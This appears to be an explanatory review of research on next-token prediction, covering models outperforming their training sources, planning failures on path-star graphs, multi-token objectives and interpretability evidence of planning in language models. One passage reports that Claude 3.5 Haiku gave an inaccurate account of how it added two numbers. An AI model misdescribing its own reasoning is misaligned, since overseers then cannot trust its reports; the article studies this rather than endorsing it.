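A predictor without information about whose turn it is does best by predicting the average of the three players' probabilities. Sampling from that average finds the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure rises to 57%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that plain sampling can't beat the best player if every player is equally likely to face each position. Let $f_1,\dots,f_k$ be the players' move distributions, $\bar f$ their average, and $R$ the average quality of the moves that a distribution produces. Then

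$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest of its values. This is a mathematical version of the critics' point about perfect prediction. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that every sufficiently low temperature beats the best player whenever always choosing the most probable move does. The ceiling in this case comes from the way the program draws moves.

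To see where the gain arose, they used Stockfish to analyse 100 games by the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40% on average, and by more than five percentage points in some positions. The gain was large in a few positions and small in the rest, as one would expect if a low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

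Voting fails when mistakes are shared. If all three players in the example preferred the same blunder, it would have a probability of 0.60, and a low temperature would make the model play it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar held back the third model. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. In common positions, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to test it.

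A rating of 1500 is also far below the ratings of the best human players. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

### Combining what different people know

Voting does little good if most people share a misconception, but a model can still outperform the people it learns from if they write mostly about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) extends the theory to this case. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptography questions, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that reproduces the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even with plain sampling. If both wrote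 equally often about both fields, the model would score only 50%.

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can outscore both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that $a$ writes. So, on average, the better expert on a question has to write more of the text about it. The expression equals 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the lawyer and the cryptographer, and zero if both write the same amount about every question.

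The researchers tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the model could not have learned them in pretraining. They trained GPT-2 on short paragraphs about these facts, written by simulated experts whose beliefs were partly wrong. In the first test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest. With 100 such experts, the model got more than 80% right when it always chose the most probable token, but did about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1. In the next test, the experts had specialities and each knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, accuracy came close to 100%.

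Questions that no single expert could answer were much harder. One expert may know where a person was born and another who governs that town, but neither can say who governs the person's birthplace. A one-billion-parameter Llama model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 examples that combined two facts from the same speciality. It correctly answered 34% of questions that combined facts from different specialities, while a shortcut based on which names and relations occur together would get 20%. Phrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right, so much of the difficulty lay in combining the facts within a forward pass.

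These conditions are easier to meet with the simulated experts than on the web. The experts' random errors were independent, whereas real authors copy from each other and often write confidently about subjects they know little about.

In all these experiments, the training data already contained the parts of a good answer. Some weak players had found the good moves, and each of the two facts was known to some expert. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model gains an ability that none of its sources has. An example would be working out the theory of a disease from the notes of doctors who don't understand it, and neither study tested for this kind of discovery.

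## What next-token training fails to teach

A model can combine the knowledge of its sources only if training makes it a good predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small path-finding task on which next-token training fails to do this. The task has an easy solution, the networks they tested can represent it, and a program can generate any amount of training data, yet the trained models do no better than guessing.

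### The path-star task

The task uses a graph in which several separate paths of equal length lead away from one central node. Here is an example with two paths:

```
7 → 3 → 9 → 4 → 12
7 → 8 → 1 → 15 → 6
```

The prompt lists the eight edges in random order, for example "1→15, 7→3, 4→12, 8→1, 9→4, 7→8, 15→6, 3→9", followed by the start (7) and the goal (6). The model has to write the path between them, which is 7, 8, 1, 15, 6. Each graph gets new random numbers, so memorizing earlier answers doesn't help.

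The easy solution is to work backwards. Only one edge ends at 6, and it comes from 15. Only one ends at 15, and it comes from 1, which follows 8. So the path starts with 8. But the model has to write 8 before any of the other nodes, so it must do this search internally.

Teacher forcing gives the model the true path so far at every position, which makes most of the answer trivial:

| Node to predict | True path in the input | Simple rule that finds the node |
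|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | None, because edges lead from 7 to both 3 and 8 |
| 1 | 7, 8 | Find the edge that starts at 8 |
| 15 | 7, 8, 1 | Find the edge that starts at 1 |
| 6 | 7, 8, 1, 15 | Find the edge that starts at 15 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this edge-following rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that uses it gives node 8 a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69, and predicts the other three nodes almost perfectly. When it has to write the whole path itself, it picks a branch at random, follows it without a mistake and ends at the wrong node half the time.

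The model could still learn to search backwards from its error on the first node, but this is hard. The search takes three lookups, from 6 to 15, from 15 to 1 and from 1 to 8. Suppose the network could learn any of ten operations for each lookup. Only one of the 1,000 combinations predicts the first node better than chance, so getting one or two lookups right doesn't lower the loss, and the gradient doesn't point towards the right combination. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of lookups. The training answer includes the intermediate results of the search, nodes 15 and 1, which could have helped the model learn it. But the model already predicts them by following edges, so they contribute almost no gradient.

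The experiments used two transformers and Mamba, a state space model, with 200,000 training graphs for each shape. The models learned to reproduce all the training answers, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than chance, which is 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers put a randomly chosen neighbour of the start into the answer, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, even when it was the wrong one.

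Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. The first reversed the answer, so that the model writes 6, 15, 1, 8, 7. Each node then follows from the one before by a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. The second, called teacherless training, replaces the answer in the input with a dummy symbol, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples too. In one such run, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards.

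Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that ordinary text causes similar problems. A novelist may decide on a character's backstory, then invent a conflict that the backstory will resolve, but the novel presents the conflict first. A model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory in its input, without learning how to plan the three together. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary conflicts with contrived resolutions, but they have not tested this.

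### Predicting more than one token

A milder remedy than teacherless training leaves the true text in the input but asks for several future tokens at each position. In multi-token prediction, the network has $k$ output layers, called heads. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on, all from the same text. The loss averages their errors:

$$L^{(k)}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

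Here $p_m$ is the probability from head $m$, and $k=1$ gives the ordinary loss. In the example, when the text ends with the start node 7, the second head has to predict 1, but it can't follow the edge from 8 because 8 isn't in its input yet.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small transformers with multi-token prediction, then generated text one token at a time using only the first head. The output format and generation loop were therefore the same as in an ordinary model, and only the training objective differed. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict two tokens at a time raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

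They also tried two harder tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true.

| Tokens predicted in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 62.1% | 62.8% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 69.5% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

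The gain on 3-SAT is very large, but only when the model is trained to predict more than one extra token. On Countdown, the model trained on next-token prediction already solved most of the problems. Training it to predict a second token made no difference, and training it to predict seven tokens added less than five points.

To explain why the method works, Huang and colleagues analysed the smallest version of the path task. Suppose the paths are 7→3→9 and 7→8→1, and the goal is 1. When the text ends with 7, the first head has to predict 8 and the second has to predict 1. The second head can copy the goal from the prompt. In their simplified two-layer transformer, this head reads directly from the first layer, so its task trains that layer to pick out the goal. The second layer then has to find the edge that ends at the goal and read off its starting node, 8. In next-token training, the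 only training signal for both layers is a shared error on the final prediction, and neither layer learns its part.

The proof covers only this simplified network and graph, but Huang and colleagues found the same pattern of attention in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths.

Multi-token training does more than remove the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also used tree-shaped graphs that branch at every node on the path, so a model can never determine the next step just by following edges. Models trained on next-token prediction learned this task, and improved with more data and larger size. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

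Multi-token prediction also fails on longer paths. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two-path graphs of length six and eight. A model trained to predict one extra token failed on both, and even four extra heads did not solve the longer graph. The researchers then replaced the extra tokens with a summary of the rest of the answer. A single extra head predicted which tokens would appear there, in any order, and the model reached perfect accuracy on both graphs.

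The summary probably works because it contains problems of every difficulty. From the start node, the extra head has to predict all the nodes on the correct path. The node just before the goal takes one backward lookup and the one before that takes two, so the model can learn the search one step at a time. At the start of a long path, multi-token prediction covers only the next few nodes, which are farthest from the goal and so take the most lookups. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) similarly reports that four-head multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy.

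Predicting further ahead can also teach a model steps that don't exist. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. With a two-token objective, training also strengthened the step from A to D, which is on neither route. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to predict E two steps after A rewarded a step from A to either one. In larger experiments, adding a loss that ties the predictions further ahead to the model's own later hidden states reduced such errors.

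### When the graph is in the weights

Next-token training can succeed on a much larger version of the task if the model has memorized the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used one fixed graph for all training and test examples. In some training examples, the model was given a node and had to name a neighbour, so that it would store every edge in its parameters. In others, it was given the last node of a path and had to write out the whole path from the centre. The model was then tested on paths it had never had to write out, although it had learned each of their edges separately.

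Transformers and Mamba reached accuracy as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of six to ten steps. They did well even when trained only on the first node of each path, which removes the shortcut but also any help from the later nodes. According to the earlier argument, finding the right chain of up to ten lookups from that signal alone should be practically impossible.

The models appear to have avoided the chain of lookups. During training, the embeddings of nodes on the same path became similar, so the last node's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. Finding the first step then takes one comparison instead of ten lookups. The same arrangement appeared when the models were trained only on edges, not on finding paths. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, so that edges could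 be stored only as separate facts, the models failed to find paths.

A pretrained language model also keeps most of its knowledge in its parameters, so this version may be closer than the original to how it uses facts. However, Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that the evidence comes from symbolic tasks and similar reasoning over facts in natural language has had mixed results. Their large graphs also required training on every edge in both directions, which ordinary text often doesn't provide.

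### How far ahead a model can plan without writing

Models can learn some look-ahead even when the graph is in the prompt. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured latent planning, in which a model works out later steps internally without writing them down. They asked only for the first node on the correct path, so the model had no later nodes to predict by following edges. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth (the number of steps from the centre to the goal) and counted that depth as learned if accuracy was reliably above chance for at least one number of paths.

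| Model and training | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested beyond their training depth | 8 |
| Model trained to write out the backward search | 20, the most tested |

The small transformer's success at depth three contradicts the view that next-token training can't teach this task at all. GPT-4o got only two steps further. The large models were much better at handling many paths at once, but they never beat chance when trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight. Some models trained on shorter paths could solve graphs of those depths, so the models that failed were able to carry out the method but lacked a training signal that led to it.

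Models learned the task easily when they were trained to write out the backward search before answering, reaching depth 20 after only 20 training updates. This agrees with Malach's result that a next-token predictor can learn complex functions when its training text includes the intermediate steps. In the path-star task, the answer contains the intermediate steps, but they come after the token that depends on them.

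Mixing easy and hard examples also removes much of the difficulty. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with an even mix of look-ahead distances. The models solved new graphs almost perfectly, and according to Xu and colleagues, models trained this way can look at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass. A model trained on distances up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. A longer path requires only another round of the same lookup, so a model that has learned to look two steps ahead has learned most of what it needs to look three steps ahead.

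The network's design allows much deeper search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer in which each layer beyond a minimum depth doubles how far ahead it can check whether one node leads to another. It also proves that training on written search steps can produce a basic two-layer version if the first layer is fixed and the mix of examples is specially designed.

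These results make the next-token objective seem less likely to be the root cause of the problem. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict a single token that was the whole answer, so teacher forcing could not have revealed part of it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer, with no written reasoning, would still require the model to find a complete method without any benefit from partial progress. These models needed information about the steps, which can come from written working, easier examples or additional prediction targets.

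The measured depths may not hold for other models or tasks. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, and later models may do better, particularly if they run their layers repeatedly before producing each token. Star graphs also lack the partial clues that proofs and programs often contain.

### What a minimal loss would guarantee

All these failures concern the solutions gradient descent finds. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves what would follow if training actually minimized the next-token loss. The result applies to recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal memory from one token to the next.

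Suppose we cut off a real document at some position and let the model write the next $k$ tokens. A program called a distinguisher reads the text before the cut and the $k$ tokens after it, which are either the model's or the real ones. It outputs 1 if it finds something wrong, such as a grammatical error or an invalid step in a calculation. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens than for the real ones, averaged over all positions.

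Cao and Vempala prove that minimizing the next-token loss can produce a model against which no distinguisher up to a chosen size $\ell$ and running time has an advantage above $\epsilon$. The number of nodes the network needs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{k^2}{\epsilon^4}(\ell+k)$$

and does not depend on the length of the document. If a small program can check a 50-token calculation, for example, then a moderately larger network with minimal loss will write such calculations with about the same share of errors as the training text.

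The proof uses any detectable flaw to lower the loss. If a distinguisher has an advantage $\alpha$, reducing the probability of the continuations the distinguisher flags by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ and rescaling the rest lowers the average loss per token by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. With an advantage of 0.1 and $k = 20$ tokens, the reduction is at least 0.000125. A slightly larger recurrent network can include this correction. So if training a slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no distinguisher of the chosen size can have an advantage above $\epsilon$. Nobody has to identify the distinguishers, and comparing two network sizes is enough with a probability of at least 90%.

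This is a strong answer to the claim that a loss computed one token at a time can reward only local patterns. It is compatible with the path-star failure, because the loss of a model that guesses the first node is far from the minimum. A simple program that checks whether a path ends at the goal would flag half of that model's answers on a two-path graph. The theorem therefore implies that a network with a lower loss exists, but training never reached it in the experiments.

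The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest-loss network of its size, with loss measured over the whole distribution of text rather than a finite sample. No known training method guarantees this. The bound on the network's running time also grows exponentially with $k$, so a network of moderate size might need an impractical amount of computation for each token. This is why the result does not conflict with the existence of problems such as factoring, where solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Every test also starts from real text, so the guarantee covers only $k$ tokens of the model's own writing at a time.

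### From small graphs to large pretrained models

The path-star task removes almost everything that could help a model learn to look ahead. All its examples are equally hard, the prompt gives no partial clues, and the answer gives the path without first showing the search for it. Web text, however, contains easy and hard examples of many skills, and some of it shows the intermediate steps. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) found that ordinary next-token models already contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. Some evidence also suggests that a model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line.

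If next-token pretraining still left a large gap, changing the objective should bring large gains. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) found moderate gains in programming. A 13-billion-parameter model trained to predict several tokens at once solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on the coding benchmark HumanEval, and 17% more on MBPP, another coding benchmark. But in 7-billion-parameter models, predicting two tokens made no difference on standard multiple-choice tests, and predicting four slightly lowered scores. Developers have since used multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which predicts one additional token.

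Mahajan and colleagues tested future summaries on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, training the larger ones on a trillion tokens. They used a learned summary rather than a list of every upcoming word because many of those words are impossible to predict. To create the summary, they trained a second model to read text from right to left. The main model's extra head learned to predict the second model's internal representation of the future text. The method improved on the next-token and multi-token baselines by up to 5% on mathematics and coding benchmarks. All the methods used the same data, but this one used much more computation in training because the second model was as large as the main one.

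Changing what the model reads during training can help as well. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions, blending each true token with the model's own prediction for that position so that the model could rely less on the true text. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, rose by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points across seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The blending may have made the models rely less on shortcuts, or it may simply have made them less sensitive to small changes in the input. The benchmark scores don't show which.

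In *LightMTP*, an independent comparison, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits from future summaries. They trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with several objectives, including their own, which predicts the model's later hidden states. The table gives average accuracy on 22 general benchmarks and each method's Countdown score at its best setting.

| Training objective | General benchmarks | Countdown |
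|---|---|---|
| Next token | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Several tokens, simple heads | 39.9% | 58.9% |
| Several tokens, larger heads | 39.3% | 58.1% |
| Several tokens, DeepSeek's design | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| Future summaries | 40.3% | 34.9% |
| Later hidden states (LightMTP) | 40.1% | 56.7% |

Most of the differences on general benchmarks are about as large as the variation between training runs. But all three methods that predict several tokens were worse at predicting the next one, although they had trained on 12% to 21% more text. Future summaries did about as well as next-token training on the general benchmarks, while their Countdown scores ranged from 17.7% to 47.7% across three runs. The earlier gains from future summaries came from larger models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

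The Countdown results suggest that the weakness in planning extends beyond star graphs. Models trained to look further ahead were less likely to write an early equation that made the target impossible to reach. But these models did no better on the general benchmarks, perhaps because ordinary pretraining already teaches most of what those tests require, or because the tests seldom require planning an answer before writing its first token.

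## What predictors compute inside

People who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor usually mean that naming the task explains everything the model does. Whether they are right depends on what the network learned to compute during training. Benchmark scores don't show how a network arrives at its probabilities, but researchers can study this by reading its internal activity and by changing that activity to see what happens to the output.

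### The dispute over "just"

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post argues that the task that shaped a system doesn't describe how the system works. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring survival and reproduction, but a person solving a math problem isn't thinking about either. Learning during a lifetime is a closer comparison. According to predictive coding theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. On this view, a child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", even though adding doesn't feel like predicting. Alexander concludes that next-token training can likewise build any mechanism that predicts well.

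Alexander concedes a weakness in the evolution comparison. Evolution corresponds to the companies that design models, while next-token prediction corresponds to learning inside a brain. Genes set up a brain that then learns for years, so selection for reproduction shapes any one thought only indirectly. Pretraining is much more direct because it adjusts every parameter to reduce the next-token error.

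The comparison with learning depends on predictive coding being a good account of the brain. Even if it is, the comparison is imperfect, because a child can push a cup off a table to see what happens, while a model in pretraining can't run experiments. Above all, an analogy can show only that a system trained on prediction might reason. Alexander also writes that the structures inside people and models "look like good, normal thinking", which only experiments on the networks can support.

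The AI researcher Murray Shanahan advises people to remember that language models are trained to predict the next token, because people are tempted to treat a fluent model as a person and misjudge its abilities. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes Shanahan as calling it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. But Shanahan adds that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before, so the advice is a warning about how people describe models and doesn't imply a limit on what models can do.

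Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this description stops at an arbitrary level. We could also call a model "just" a number cruncher, which would leave out what training adjusted the numbers to do. By the same reasoning, later training to answer questions gives a model a further function. Play-Doh, for example, began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started improving it as a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a product for displacing water because its maker doesn't seem to have reformulated it as a lubricant.

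Their second argument, unlike this one, applies to base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball well but is bad at describing how to whisk an egg, while another gives good baking advice. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference. The explanation has to include what each model has learned.

Another objection is that a system trained only on the form of language, the words themselves, cannot learn what the words mean. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who made this argument in 2020, imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has no useful reply because it has never connected those words with anything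 in the world.

Bender and other researchers later called language models "stochastic parrots", which produce strings of words without any knowledge of their meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this is a different criticism from calling them next-token predictors, since a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to their meaning. The bear example also depends on how little the octopus has read. A model trained on the web has been trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks. To give good advice, it needs to have learned how these things relate to each other, and experiments can test whether it has.

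### Why training on one token prepares for later ones

Pretraining can teach a model to do work that helps only with later tokens, even though each term in the loss measures the error on a single next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that when a prediction is wrong, the gradient also flows back through attention to earlier positions and adjusts the computations there that the prediction relied on.

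When a model trains on "The cat sat on the mat and purred", the error in predicting "purred" also adjusts the computation at "cat". Training can therefore teach the network to retrieve facts about cats as soon as the word appears, including facts that don't help it predict "sat". The post cites evidence that models do this. When a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, a model starts retrieving information such as its location, although the next word is probably "is".

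Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, express this mathematically by treating the parameters at each position as a separate copy. If $\theta_i$ are the parameters at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$, the gradient is

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while the terms with $j>i$ train the computation at position $i$ to help later predictions. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which leaves out the terms with $j>i$. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to help later predictions.

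The first test was an artificial task that requires preparation. At each position, a small network receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, it has to repeat the number. If the switch is on, it has to add up the values of $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. The network has only two layers, so the practical method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the sine has no use yet, and add them later. With ordinary training, the network learned to do this, and its loss was below 0.1 however rarely the switch was on. With myopic training, its loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always answers zero.

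Preparation made much less difference in ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. Without access to earlier positions, the loss was 5.33. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and only 0.12 of that, about 6%, came from training the model to prepare for later predictions. Most of the useful information was what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, features that help with the current prediction and happen to help later ones too. But the texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation to help.

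The gap grew with model size in tests of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those tests started from models already pretrained in the ordinary way, so some of the gap may come from the change in training method. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the same trend in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but the experiments were informal and the post gives no figures.

Preparing for later tokens is different from choosing tokens that make the rest of the text easier to predict. Pretraining doesn't reward choosing tokens for that purpose, because the true text continues the same way whatever the model predicts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness, and notes that it only partly holds when the training text includes language model output.

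### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyming couplet is a good test of planning because its last word has to both rhyme and make sense. A model could write most of the second line and then look for a rhyme that fits, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a replacement model to imitate part of Haiku's computation using 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognizable concept such as "rabbit" or "words that rhyme with *it*". They then traced which features influenced which others, and tested the results by changing those features in the original model.

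Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, with different words leading up to it. They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at the line break. This could make the model end the second line with "green", but the same change had no effect at any other position.

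The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. So the model was using the planned word to choose earlier words, as well as storing it. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. In a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" changed the second line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

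This is good evidence that a model trained on next-token prediction can plan a line ahead, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have missed the features. They also say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes.

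### Adding numbers and counting characters

The same method showed how the model combines facts. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas were active while it did so. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore found the state first and then its capital, although they also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating at the same time.

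To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what it computes.

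The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contains no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model used addition to predict the next tokens, which give the year. The journal publishes one volume a year, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

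*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with lines of fixed width. Suppose the width is 40 characters, the current line has 36, and the next word is "elephant". The word doesn't fit, so the next token should be a line break. To predict this, the model needs the width of earlier lines, the number of characters in the current line and the length of the next word. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it must also have learned how long each token is.

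Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the token lengths and represents the running count as a position on a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Different features are active on different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in the brain are active when an animal is in a particular location. Alexander explains that a single number that grows with the count would be too imprecise, and a separate feature for each count would take up too many dimensions. A helix in six dimensions is a compromise between the two. Attention heads, the separate units in an attention layer, then rotate, or "twist," the curves so that the model can compare the count with the width of the line.

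This is very different from a table of which tokens tend to follow which, though few people would call it thinking. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

Claude's parameters are not public, so several groups looked for planning in models that anyone can download. They used two kinds of test, which can give different results. One trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something, such as the coming rhyme, from a model's hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may never use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the later numbers, but the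 model doesn't need to plan to write them.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. One way is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose one prompt ends with "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and a second prompt replaces "fright" with "fear". If copying a hidden state from the second run into the first makes the model write a line that rhymes with "fear", the state at that position affects the rhyme.

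*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied both tests to Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the hidden state at the line break than from the positions after it. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

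The patching results were very different. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states in every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In this model, attention heads around layers 28 to 30 copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break, where later positions read it. Patching five heads reproduced about 90% of the effect of patching the best single layer. The other models could read the rhyme word directly at any point, so the copy at the line break had almost no effect. Each rate comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is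 too large for the small sample to explain.

A model that reads the rhyme word throughout the line may still be planning, since it could use that word to choose suitable words early on. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for many lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. When they used this method to switch Gemma2 9B's rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", the middle of its second line changed as well as the end, from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

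To test whether a line prepares for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model write the last word again. The model no longer had a rhyme to match, but all 23 models still returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested, though weaker in small ones. Changing the hidden state at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, a result that resembles Ma and Rui's.

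Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion with a different test. Like Maar and colleagues, they counted a model as planning only if it represented the planned word and wrote earlier words that led to it. When they changed the planned rhyme in Qwen3 models, the second line ended in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the rewritten lines led to that rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme only near the end.

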